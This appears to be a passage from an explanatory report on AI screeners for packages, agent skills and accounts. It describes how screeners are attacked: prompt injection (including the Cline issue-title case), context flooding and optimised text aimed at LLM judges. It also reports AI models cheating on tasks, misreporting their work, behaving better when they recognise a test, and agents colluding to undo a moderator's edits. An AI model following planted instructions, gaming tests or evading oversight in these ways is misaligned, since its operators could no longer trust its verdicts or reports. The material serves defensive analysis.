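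*An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with various prompts and settings. The models seldom missed most of the malicious packages, but in 51% of the configurations more than half of the flags were wrong. The sample had only 10 malicious packages and 93 safe ones. The researchers estimate that PyPI has about 73 safe packages for every malicious one, so flags would be less reliable there. If a model caught all 10 malicious packages and wrongly flagged 10 of the 93 safe ones, half its flags would be correct in the test, but only about 11% would be correct at PyPI's base rate. Ryan and colleagues recommend using such models to choose packages for people to examine.

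Registries of agent *skills* are newer. A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with code, that tells an agent how to do a task. Much of the danger can therefore lie in ordinary prose. ClawHub, the public registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, screens skills with three scanners and then has a language model, nearly always GPT-5.5, give a final verdict. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) published the results for 67,453 skills in *ClawHub Security Signals*. They work for the OpenClaw Foundation, which is behind OpenClaw, and for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners.

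The model labeled 61.9% of the skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious. The "suspicious" label, which covers 25,504 skills, means that somebody should review the skill before trusting it. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take more than 4,000 hours. Blocking them all would remove over a third of the registry, including legitimate tools. One suspicious skill, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, was a controller for Roku television devices with remote-control features that its description did not properly disclose.

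No two of the three scanners agreed on more than 10.4% of the skills that either had flagged, partly because they look for different things. NVIDIA's scanner, which looks mainly for risky instructions and excessive permissions, flagged 14 of the 206 skills that the model classified as malicious. VirusTotal, which checks files with dozens of antivirus programs, flagged 150 of them. Agreement was also low on another registry, Skills.sh, where five scanners checked 27,111 skills and only 33 were flagged by all five, according to *Context Matters* (2026).

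Low agreement between scanners does not show which one is right, and the model's verdict is itself only an AI judgement. For *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) therefore had two reviewers with security experience judge 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results. The registry's language-model scanner caught 61% of the skills that the reviewers flagged and wrongly flagged 19% of the rest. A scanner using fixed rules caught 22% and wrongly flagged 5%. The reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged.

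ClawHub's scanner missed about four in ten of the skills that human reviewers flagged. The reviewers flagged anything that deserved a closer look, so this figure is not a miss rate for malware. The sample also came from only 276 skills, whose files the researchers could match exactly to an earlier copy. But a registry that uses its scanner to decide what people should review needs the scanner to find such cases.

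The security company Tenable has designed a slower process for its registry of cybersecurity agents. Tenable's *Introducing the CyberAgents Exchange AI Inspector* describes a baseline check for every submission and a deeper review for risky ones. The deeper review combines an automated scan, analysis by an OpenAI model chosen to suit the risk, and human review. Tenable also installs the submission in an isolated environment and compares its behaviour with its documentation. Reviewers look harder at any code that a model refuses to analyse. Approval covers one exact version, and any material change needs a new review.

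Tenable gives no error rates, so outsiders can't compare its process with the others. Running a submission should reveal behaviour that a scanner reading the text would miss, but Koc and colleagues warn that such testing is expensive and hard to do for a whole registry. Tenable had just over 100 listings to review, while ClawHub had more than 65,000 in June 2026, nearly twice as many as three months earlier.

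## How well can AI detect coordinated fake accounts?

A good enough screener could find malicious code by reading the package that contains it, but a fake account may show nothing wrong on its own. Its photograph, work history and posts can all be plausible, and the only problem may be that the same person runs forty others. Comparing accounts can reveal this, but studying them one at a time can hide it, as *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) points out.

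Researchers have built two kinds of detector. An *account-level* detector classifies a single account, usually as human or automated. A *coordination* detector looks for groups of accounts that behave more alike than independent users would. An account-level detector might flag a harmless weather bot but miss forty fake accounts that a paid team runs by hand. On a marketplace for agents, where every seller is automated, knowing that an applicant is a bot doesn't help the buyer.

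### Judging one account at a time

An account-level detector can use an account's profile, posts and connections. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines the profile with the posts and the account's pattern of activity. It writes each account's history as a string of letters, one letter each for an original post, a repost and a reply. It measures how far the string can be compressed, because repetitive activity compresses well. It also runs two detectors of AI-written text on the posts, and a neural network combines everything into a verdict.

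TRACE-Bot correctly classified 98.46% of the 456 test accounts from Fox8-23, a collection of 1,140 Twitter bots that posted AI-written text and 1,140 genuine users. It missed three bots and wrongly flagged four genuine users, a false positive rate of about 1.8%. On BotSim-24, whose bots come from a simulation, it correctly classified 97.50% of accounts.

Half the accounts in that test were bots, which makes the flags look more reliable than they would be on most platforms. At the same error rates, on a platform with 10,000 accounts where one in ten is a bot, TRACE-Bot would flag about 987 bots and 158 people. If only one in a hundred were a bot, it would flag about 99 bots and 174 people, so most of its flags would be wrong.

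Wang and colleagues repeated the tests with some of the evidence removed. Using the profile alone, the detector was 98.46% accurate on Fox8-23 and 99.00% on BotSim-24, so adding posts and activity did not improve accuracy. Without the profile, accuracy fell to 92.76% and 78.25%. The profile may have helped so much partly because the genuine users in Fox8-23 came from older, separate collections. Profile data include the date the account opened and many of its settings, so the detector may partly have learned which collection an account came from. That would not help on a real platform, where bots and people sign up side by side.

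An account's connections are harder to fake than its profile, and detectors that use them have done well in the past. In *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five of these detectors on a mix of 1,000 real human accounts and 1,000 bots from GraphMind, a simulated network in which the bots' links to each other resemble those among people. The five detectors classified about 60% to 77% of accounts correctly, depending on the detector and the language model behind the bots. A text-only detector classified 47% to 51% correctly, no better than chance.

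Bu and colleagues trained the same five network detectors on TwiBot-22, an older collection of bots, where they scored only 74% to 82%. One did about as well on the new bots, while the worst affected fell from 82% to about 60%. The detectors had scored 74% to 98% across all the older collections, but using that range as the baseline exaggerates the drop, because the versions tested on the new bots were trained on TwiBot-22.

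Detection results vary widely. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 215 papers, cites accuracy above 98% in some experiments, while in others up to 29.6% of AI-driven bots escaped detection.

An LLM judge can also detect bots without any training on labelled examples. *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (Orenstein and Birman, 2026) tested three small open models on the profiles and posts of 2,000 Twitter accounts, half of them bots. Llama classified 91% of the accounts correctly, catching 99% of the bots but wrongly flagging 18% of the humans. Gemma was correct 89% of the time, and Mistral only 52%, because it labelled nearly every account human.

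The researchers then altered the bots' material to mislead the judges. Under the more damaging kind of attack, Gemma's average accuracy fell from 89% to 47%. The researchers report this as a "48% reduction", which is relative to the original accuracy, and the drop is about 43 percentage points. Across all the attacks, Llama and Gemma averaged 73%, down from 90% before any attack. In the researchers' defence, LSABRE, several models first vote on whether the material has been tampered with. If they suspect it has, the system adds warnings to the judge's instructions. With LSABRE, accuracy under attack was 86%.

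LSABRE still wrongly flagged 13% of genuine users, which would be far too many for a platform that removes accounts automatically. All three models are much weaker than the best current ones, so the accuracy figures probably understate what an LLM judge can now do. When Orenstein and Birman repeated the test without attacks about six months later, Gemma scored ten percentage points lower and Llama six, which they suspected was due to changes in the models. A platform would need to test its screener more than once to notice such a drop.

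### Linking accounts that behave alike

Coordination detectors assume that genuine users behave at least somewhat individually. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) gives a typical procedure. It calculates five similarities for each pair of accounts, based on whom they repost and which hashtags, links, words and images they use. It discards the weak similarities and connects any two accounts that still have at least one. Each connected group is a possible campaign.

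The details matter, and a small example shows why. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, score each pair of accounts like this:

w = c / √(n₁ × n₂)

Here c is the number of matching pairs of posts, such as two posts of the same link within an hour, and n₁ and n₂ are how many posts each account made. The counts below are invented. A, B and C are small accounts, and D and E are newspapers.

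| Pair | Posts by each account | Matches | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20 | 8 | 0.40 |
| B and C | 20 | 6 | 0.30 |
| A and C | 20 | 1 | 0.05 |
| D and E | 400 | 40 | 0.10 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the detector links A to B and B to C, so all three form one group, although A and C have almost nothing in common. It leaves out the newspapers, even though they have by far the most matches. Antonakaki and Ioannidis found it essential to divide by the number of posts, because their first version ranked large news channels above the real campaigns.

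Raising the threshold to 0.35 would drop C from the group, and lowering it to 0.08 would flag the newspapers as a suspected campaign. The scores also don't show whether C belongs to a campaign or simply likes B's posts. *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* (2025) found that the choice of clustering algorithm strongly affected the resulting groups.

People also act alike for innocent reasons, such as repeating the same joke, following the same match or reacting to the same news. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that viral trends and hashtags can produce such alignment without manipulation. The usual clustering methods will find groups even in random data. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, argue that a group counts as evidence of coordination only if chance and ordinary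 habits cannot explain it.

The method tests for coordination one pair of accounts at a time. If two accounts shared the same link, it measures how soon one followed the other. It then replaces the real times with random ones 100 times and counts how often the random gap is at least as short as the real one. The resulting p-value is small if the two accounts acted closer together in time than chance would explain.

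But "chance" can be defined in several ways. Under one definition, an account might post at any time while it is active. A stricter one keeps to each account's usual posting hours, so that two people who both post at lunchtime don't look suspicious. Another allows for how quickly a particular link spread among everyone. Iannucci and colleagues tried four definitions on 26 known influence operations. For most of the seven kinds of behaviour they studied, the choice of definition changed how detectable the operations appeared to be.

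Their mathematics also puts a limit on what any detector can find. They convert each p-value into a score, −ln(p) − 1, which averages zero for pairs of independent accounts. The average among pairs in a campaign is the signal strength, μ. For a fairly small campaign of k accounts among n, no test can be reliable if μ is below roughly

√(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1))

Among 10,000 accounts, a campaign of 100 becomes detectable at a signal of about 0.31, and a campaign of ten at about 1.24. These signals correspond to geometric mean p-values of about 0.27 for pairs in the larger campaign and 0.11 for pairs in the smaller one, compared with 0.37 for pairs of independent accounts. The larger campaign can be detected when it is much less synchronised because weak evidence can be combined across 4,950 pairs of accounts rather than 45.

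This limit is theoretical, and methods fast enough that a platform could run them may need a stronger signal. The model also treats every pair of accounts as independent, which isn't true of real accounts. But the mathematics supports combining several kinds of evidence. With four independent signals of equal strength, such as links, hashtags, replies and reposts, each needs to be only half as strong as a single signal would.

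Iannucci and colleagues found that their search methods nearly always returned groups linked significantly more tightly than chance would explain, even when those groups were not the operation they were looking for. An AI screener that reports a dense cluster may therefore have found a fan club rather than a network of coordinated fake accounts.

### When language models write the posts

Many coordination detectors look for copied text, shared links or posts that appear at the same moment. Operators can now easily avoid all three, and *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites evidence that coordinated accounts already vary their timing and language. To measure how much this matters, Antonakaki and Ioannidis planted their own campaigns among real posts.

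They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran between March and August 2025. They then added groups of five, ten or twenty invented channels, with posts written by a language model. Each invented channel imitated the style of a real one and had ten ordinary news posts a day. In most campaigns, it also had four posts a day that pushed the campaign's story. The stories were fictional, and none of the invented posts went out on Telegram.

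The researchers tried 20 kinds of campaign, generated each one three times, and ran five detectors on the results. The table gives the AUC for some of the campaigns with ten channels. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen campaign channel a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Campaign | Identical text | Shared links | Timing | Similar words | Similar meaning |
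|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied posts, published together | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded posts, published together | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Reworded posts, spread over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| The same, half in Russian and half in English | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Reworded posts, vague story, once a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
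| Posts in each channel's own style, vague story, once a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The first three detectors worked only on the behaviour they were designed to find. None of these campaigns shared a link, for example, but the link detector perfectly identified a campaign that did. The detector for similar meaning did much better, finding every campaign that posted its story four times a day. It uses a language model to turn each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers even in different languages.

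The respectable AUCs in the last two rows are misleading. An investigator would probably start with the most suspicious channels, and among the top ten, only 10% belonged to the campaign in the first case and 3% in the second. Choosing ten channels at random would have given about 5%. Some genuine channels were so alike that they filled the top of the list.

A platform could lower its threshold to catch these quiet campaigns. Antonakaki and Ioannidis calculated how many genuine channels the detector would wrongly flag if it had to find eight of the ten campaign channels. It would flag at most 0.3% of them for the busy campaigns, but 16.6%, or about 32 channels, for the quiet campaign that was hardest to detect, so four out of five flags there would be wrong.

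Those errors varied widely by type of channel. The detector wrongly flagged 30% of channels with an "alternative geopolitics" outlook, 29% of those that compile public reports about the wars, and 27% of those aligned with Iran. It wrongly flagged 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones, and 0% of Israeli ones. The detector for similar words made different mistakes, flagging 62.5% of Israeli channels and 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones for one campaign during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran.

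The 62.5% for Israeli channels is five out of only eight, so the exact rates don't mean much. A plausible cause of the pattern is that channels relaying the same news agencies or official statements publish similar posts, whoever runs them. Neither detector takes politics into account, but a platform that acted on their flags would remove channels from some political communities far more often than from others.

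The planted channels were also only two weeks old, and real operations often use older accounts. On the other hand, the researchers tested only for coordination. In a separate test, a simple classifier could usually tell their model's posts from those of real channels, so a screener might have caught some campaigns by their style. Style becomes a less useful clue as more honest people use AI to write.

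Antonakaki and Ioannidis also tested the detectors on a simulated version of Telegram, where a language model wrote both the campaign channels' posts and the ordinary channels' posts. Even the detector for similar meaning did little better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.6. To find 80% of the campaign channels, it had to flag more than half of the ordinary ones. This was mainly because the simulated channels were about 40 times more alike than the real ones, so the whole network looked like a campaign. The campaign channels also published more ordinary posts than in the first experiment, which probably made them harder to find.

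A single model played all the simulated channels, and they all reacted to the same official sources, so real agents would vary more. But if many honest sellers on an agent marketplace use the same few models, their descriptions and messages could be similar enough to cause the same problem.

Some ordinary channels in the simulation also repeated the campaign's story in their own words, and the detector flagged several of them. A screener that judges only by content can't easily distinguish the people who run a campaign from the people it has persuaded.

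Agents may not need to discuss a plan to act together. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network of 50 agents and told ten of them to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. Telling those ten who their teammates were produced nearly as much coordination as having them discuss and vote on a strategy every five rounds. Their posts became more alike and they reposted the same things, which should help a coordination detector. But if the agents were only told who their teammates were, an investigator would find no messages in which they agreed on a strategy. The evidence of a common purpose would be in their operator's instructions, which a platform normally can't see.

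### What takedowns leave out

Antonakaki and Ioannidis knew which channels belonged to their campaigns because they had created them. Real platforms rarely have this *ground truth*, meaning a reliable record of which accounts are fake or coordinated. Researchers usually have to rely on the accounts that a platform has removed, which leaves out any it failed to catch.

Suppose 100 campaigns are active on a platform, which finds and removes 40 of them, mostly because their accounts copied each other's posts. A researcher tests a new detector on those 40 and it catches 38, an apparent detection rate of 95%. If the detector also works only on copied posts, it may miss all of the other 60, and its true rate would be 38%. If it catches all 60, its true rate is 98%. The researcher can't determine the true rate from this test because it includes only campaigns the platform had already found.

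The missing labels also distort the false positive rate. The test treats every account the platform left alone as genuine, so if the detector finds one of the 60 unknown campaigns, the test counts those accounts as false positives.

Platforms' own reports have the same gap. LinkedIn's breakdown of the fake accounts it removes shows how early it caught them, but omits fake accounts that nobody noticed. If the total rises from one year to the next, LinkedIn may be getting better at finding fakes, or there may be more of them. Telegram publishes no takedown data.

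The same caution applies to other counts in this field. Investigators can count only the hijacked GitHub accounts they identified behind the November 2026 attack. Researchers used a detection method to flag high shares of raters on the ERC-8004 registers for Sybil behaviour, but they had no complete list of fake raters to check the results against.

AI companies can also look for campaigns by checking what their users ask a model to write, which could reveal an operation before it posts anything. But each company sees only the requests to its own models, and it may not know where the text ends up or whether anyone reads it. Antonakaki and Ioannidis wrote their campaigns with an open model on their own equipment, so no AI company would have had a record of them. A company's count of banned operations therefore leaves out anyone who does the same.

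Platforms could get better evidence by planting test campaigns, as Datadog's attack testers did for BewAIre. They could also have investigators examine a random sample of the accounts the detector passed. Random checks would be expensive if campaigns are rare, but they are one of the few ways to learn about campaigns the detector misses.

### A test that always finds coordination

Even with detailed logs, an analyst can easily produce false proof of coordination. In mid-2026, thousands of AI agents used a small German wiki to pass each other answers to research tasks. Murtuza (2026) tried to measure their coordination from the wiki's public logs in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, but the first attempt went wrong.

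Agents working together should often edit the same page within a short time of each other. Murtuza collected pairs of edits made close together on the same page, counted how many pairs came from two different agents, and compared that count with the counts after randomly shuffling the agents' names. A real count far above the shuffled ones would suggest coordination.

The mistake was to keep only the pairs by different agents before running the test. Suppose there are 100 pairs of edits, 60 of them by two different agents. The faulty method throws away the other 40, so all the remaining pairs are by different agents. Shuffling the names can never produce more than 60 such pairs and will usually produce fewer, because some pairs will end up with the same name twice. The real data will therefore look unusual even if the agents were ignoring each other.

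In the wiki data, all 2,286,667 pairs were by different agents, and the p-value was about 0.0005, the lowest a test with 2,000 shuffles can give. This looked like overwhelming evidence of coordination and agreed with what people already believed about the incident. Murtuza noticed the problem only because the two totals were exactly the same.

The corrected test chose the pairs of edits without looking at the agents' names. It also left out agents with fewer than five edits and a few pages that nearly everyone edited, such as the front page. In 24,052 of the remaining 27,162 pairs (88.55%), the two edits came from different agents. Shuffling the names gave a higher share, which means that agents followed up their own edits more often than expected by chance, often because one agent was building a long page of links. By this measure, the result was evidence against coordination.

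Yet the text of the agents' messages showed that they were cooperating. Murtuza first searched for general words such as "message" and "reply", and found only 33 matches among 13,692 edits. Murtuza then read some of the edits and found that the agents had their own vocabulary, including "relay", "cohort" and "timer". A search for those terms and similar signs found 4,320 edits, or 31.6% of the total. Some of those edits may not have been attempts to cooperate, but many plainly passed on answers or asked other agents for updates. The logs also contain 62 edits, linked to specific deletions by the wiki's moderator, in which 53 different agents put back what the moderator had removed.

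This is a good reason for an AI screener to read what applicants write as well as count their actions. A language model could have read all 13,692 edits without first being given the right keywords. The task would have been easy, though, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing on a public wiki.

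## Can an applicant manipulate the screener?

If a screener reads what applicants write, every applicant can address it directly. Some will want a better verdict. Others may want the screener's own permissions and may not care whether their application succeeds.

### One stream of text

Prompt injection works because a language model processes its instructions and the applicant's material as one text. A database can store a visitor's name without running it as a command, but a model has only its training to distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest of the text.

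Developers can label the applicant's text as untrusted and tell the model never to obey it. Microsoft recommends this, but only as one layer of defence, since the labels are themselves text. Wibowo and Polyzos also consider instructions insufficient on their own. They describe an attack that fills the model's limited context with harmless material until its safety instructions drop out. A screener that reads very large pull requests could lose its instructions this way unless the surrounding software keeps them in place.

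Applicants can also put text where people won't see it. Microsoft's researchers found injection attempts in public repositories that used AI tools from several vendors. One was in a part of an issue (a bug report or request) that browsers don't display, but a model reading the raw text still receives it. Another, on a copy of a documentation project, looked like an ordinary feature request but got an AI bot to add hidden malicious code to a page. The change was then ready for someone to merge, and a maintainer might check it less closely because it came from the project's own bot.

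### The Cline compromise

Cline is an AI coding assistant with about five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers began using Claude to sort incoming GitHub issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start Claude by opening an issue, and the issue's title went straight into Claude's prompt. Claude could also run commands on the machine that handled the job.

The sorting job could not change Cline's code and had no release credentials. But it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with another job that published a test version of Cline every night. An attacker who controlled the sorting job could plant files for the nightly job to load. The nightly job had release credentials that also worked for ordinary releases.

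In *Clinejection*, Adnan Khan (2026) describes how he found this flaw and reported it to Cline on 1 January. He tried to reach the company several more times, then published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the sorting job within 30 minutes.

Khan had demonstrated only the first step, and only on his own copy of Cline's repository, where Claude Opus 4.5 followed an instruction planted in an issue title in every test. He inferred the later steps from how Cline had set up its jobs and from a technique he had used elsewhere.

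The later theft is a separate matter. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), an unauthorised party used a stolen token on 17 February to publish a new version of Cline's command-line tool on npm. The only change was an added line that installed OpenClaw, which is not malware. The release stayed up for about eight hours. Cline had meant to cancel the token on 9 February but deleted the wrong one, and the page where it checked for active tokens showed none. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) notes that Cline's audit found no unauthorised releases of its code-editor extension, which is much more widely used.

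The evidence connecting the flaw to the theft is circumstantial. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) reports recovering a deleted issue from 28 January whose title closely resembled Khan's tests. Khan's copy of the repository was public, so a stranger could have found the tests there before Khan published anything. Khan also noticed that some of Cline's nightly jobs failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way typical of his own attack tool.

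Bargury concluded with high confidence that whoever opened the issue stole the credentials and published the package, probably as a demonstration. But *Claude Code transcript* (2026), which includes a draft of the forensic report, leaves open whether a third party published it. Khan called the sorting job the most obvious way in, but was not sure. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* likewise says only that someone "reportedly" exploited the injection. The token theft and the unauthorised release are certain. The thief probably got in through the injection, but nobody has publicly identified the thief.

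### Taking away the permissions

Claude's task at Cline was only to sort and answer issues. It had no authority to approve code, so better judgement about contributors would not have closed the route that Khan found, but fewer permissions would have. Khan recommended limiting Claude to reading files and a few necessary GitHub commands, keeping the shared cache out of release jobs, and using separate credentials for test versions.

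Microsoft recommends a more general "Rule of Two". An AI job should never combine all three: handling untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. A screener can't avoid untrusted input, so it must give up at least one of the other two, and can often give up both. For example, a screener with no secrets, no web access and no ability to run commands could return a single label to ordinary software. A successful injection could then produce a wrong label but couldn't steal a release token.

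These restrictions have to cover every tool. Anthropic had isolated the command tool in its GitHub integration for Claude, but Microsoft found that the file-reading tool could still reach an access key. In a laboratory test, Microsoft's researchers got Claude to reveal the key by presenting the request as a compliance check. Anthropic closed the gap on 5 May 2026, six days after Microsoft reported it.

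A model's setting also affects how often attacks succeed. VentureBeat reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment, an attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The two settings differ in more than permissions, but a screener that only needs to read code does not need to control a desktop.

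### Changing the verdict

Even if the screener has no permissions worth stealing, an applicant can still try to influence its judgement. Al Masoud and colleagues collected the results of attacks on LLM judges. The success rates below come from different experiments, so they aren't directly comparable.

| Attack | Judges | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | Open models | 50–68% |
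| Planted instructions | GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | 27–44% |
| Text optimised by a program | Four open models | 89–99% |
| Optimised text reused on another judge | GPT-4 | 79% |
| Optimised text reused on another judge | Claude 3 Sonnet | 88% |
| Answers with almost no content | Various, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 | Up to 80–90% |

In the optimised attacks, a program repeatedly adjusts the attacker's text until the judge picks it over competing answers, while keeping it natural enough to avoid simple filters. The attacker needs to control only one submission and doesn't need to see the others. The best handwritten attacks in that experiment succeeded about 40% of the time.

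The near-empty answers worked because the judges tended to solve the problem themselves instead of assessing the answer they were given. A screener that did this would credit the applicant with the screener's own work. Further training on such answers, marked as wrong, brought the error rate close to zero.

A short phrase that raises any text's score works better when the judge scores one item at a time than when it compares two, because two items that both contain the phrase can't both win. A purchasing agent that compares sellers may therefore be somewhat harder to fool this way than a project that scores each pull request separately.

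Most of these judges are several generations old, and the rates are probably far too high for current ones, but the experiments are still useful for comparing defences. In one set, attackers got past individual defences 32% to 67% of the time, while a committee of seven different models cut their success rate to between 10% and 19%. A committee costs about seven times as much to run, though, and protects less if the same text works on most of its members. Changing only the template for the judge's prompt altered its robustness by up to 40 percentage points. The warnings that LSABRE adds for judges of social media accounts also helped.

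An attacker can also target the judge's criteria. In another experiment described by Al Masoud and colleagues, small edits to the criteria cut a judge's accuracy on questions of harmlessness by up to 27.9%, though the judge still did well on the usual validation tests. Independent evaluators rated the edited criteria more highly than the originals. A maintainer might well approve such an edit, and routine testing might not reveal the damage.

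Projects that keep their screening rules in the same repository as their code are especially vulnerable, because a pull request can change both. Hackerbot-claw tried a cruder version of this attack at ambient-code by replacing Claude's instructions. A project can prevent this by always loading the rules from a protected copy instead of the version under review. If a screener is trained on past decisions, the records of those decisions need similar protection. In one experiment, corrupting 1% of a judge's training data tripled the attacker's score.

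### How well current models resist

Newer models follow planted instructions much less often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company. Gray Swan collected attacks from public competitions, chose 1,804 that worked on several models, and tried them in 37 scenarios. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts.

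| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, while most of the rest were between 24% and 53%. So a project's choice of model could matter a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, did at least about as well as Opus 5 on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

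The rates also depend on which attacks the testers use. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 2.0% rate for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on an earlier version of the benchmark. By September, the results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and Opus 5's rate was 4.8%. The newer attacks probably explain most of the increase. An attacker who designed attacks specifically for Fable 5.1 might likewise exceed the 1.0% rate.

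The benchmark tests whether an agent takes a harmful action, such as sending out private data or deleting files, rather than whether it gives a wrong verdict. Scoring a poor pull request 7 instead of 4 is much less obvious, and a model trained to refuse dangerous actions may not detect a problem. The low rates are good evidence about attacks like the one on Cline, but weaker evidence about flattery, false claims of prior approval and other attempts to improve a score.

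Software around the model can reduce the attack success rate further. Anthropic tested a browser agent against an attacker that tried and combined many known techniques. With Claude Opus 4.5, the success rate was 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with Anthropic's older safeguards and 1.4% with its improved ones. In some of its products, Anthropic now uses one check for planted instructions in incoming material and another to block dangerous actions. A screener that only returns a label would gain little from the second check, because returning a wrong label is the same kind of action as returning a correct one.

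### What a thousand attempts would do

Even a small success rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. Take the 21.7% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts that Datadog cites for Claude Opus 4.6. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 100 fail is 78.3%, and 1,000 attempts are ten such batches:

1 − 0.783¹⁰ ≈ 0.91

The attacker would have about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once, even though each attempt has only about a 0.24% chance of success, or one in 400.

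Published results suggest that repeated prompt injection attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers' success rate against Opus 4.5 was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% after ten and 99% after 100.

One likely reason is that some targets are more vulnerable than others. Suppose half of all screeners resist every attack, and each attempt on the other half has a 10% chance of success. The average success rate for a single attempt is 5%. After 100 attempts, nearly all the vulnerable screeners have failed, so the overall rate levels off near 50%. Someone who runs one screener can't tell from the average which half it is in.

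If attackers don't learn from their failures, such differences can only slow the increase, so we should expect at most 91% after 1,000 attempts. Attackers who do learn could exceed that. Explaining rejections makes learning easier, although honest applicants need the explanations too.

Rate limits slow an attacker down, but less so if the attacker has many accounts. At five applications a week per account, 1,000 attempts would take one account almost four years and forty accounts five weeks. Banning accounts after a failed attack helps more. If the screener recognises half of the failed attempts on Opus 4.6 and the project bans the account each time, an account lasts about two attempts. Each account then has roughly a 0.5% chance of success, so the attacker needs about 140 accounts for a 50% chance of at least one success.

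A project can't limit attempts made on a copy of its system. Khan tested his attack on a copy of Cline's repository, paying for Claude himself, so Cline received no failed attempts that could have warned it. Many open-source projects publish their automated jobs, including the model and prompt they use, so an attacker can practise on an exact copy many times and submit only the version that works. A project could keep part of its prompt private or vary the model, but text optimised against one model often works on others. Limiting the screener's permissions still reduces the damage a successful attack can do.

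### Behaving well on trial

An applicant can mislead a screener without planting instructions, by behaving well until it gets in. *Trial tasks* are meant to reveal how an agent behaves before it receives real access. A buyer might give an unknown seller ten datasets for which the buyer already has the correct results. A software project might let an agent work in an isolated copy of its repository that contains a fake password no honest contributor would need. Tenable similarly runs submissions in isolation.

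The agent may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) gave Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, sometimes adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without that line and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

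Suppose an agent cheats on 34% of ordinary tasks but only 7% of those it recognises as tests, and that whether it cheats on one task is independent of the others. A trial of ten tasks it didn't recognise as tests would catch it cheating at least once about 98% of the time. If it recognised all ten, that would fall to 52%, so nearly half of such agents would pass with perfect records.

Peralice calls the result very tentative. The work took a couple of days, and the comparison used a single task. On a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. Peralice at first thought the automated grader had wrongly flagged some of those runs, because the model's explanations sounded honest, but then found that the model had described numbers that didn't match its code. A hurried reviewer could make the same mistake with an applicant's account of its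 own work.

Anthropic's own figures also suggest that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Investigators examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity during simulated conversations, and an AI judge scored whether awareness of a test had influenced the model's behaviour. The judge found such an influence in 43% of conversations, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which discusses these figures, points out that Anthropic didn't report how the behaviour changed, so the 43% figure doesn't show that the model behaved worse when it believed the situation was real.

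A maintainer vetting a stranger's agent can observe only what the agent does, and may miss some of that, whereas Anthropic can also examine the internals of its own model. In tests, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among the most capable models at completing hidden side tasks without detection.

A dishonest operator can manipulate a trial even if the agent can't recognise tests. The operator can tell the agent to behave well for its first twenty jobs, or use a careful model during the trial and switch to another one afterwards. Even a very realistic trial would then be weak evidence of later conduct.

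Trials work better if they look like ordinary work. Peralice's comparison suggests that leaving off the label can make a large difference with some models. A buyer could go further and use real, low-risk jobs as trials, then secretly recheck some of the agent's work after admitting it. If the buyer rechecks one job in ten at random, and each check reliably finds bad work, the buyer has about a 65% chance of catching an agent that spoils ten jobs. But the chance of catching the first spoiled job is only 10%, which is too low if that job gives the agent access to the payroll.

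## Do AI judges favour other AIs and repeat each other's mistakes?

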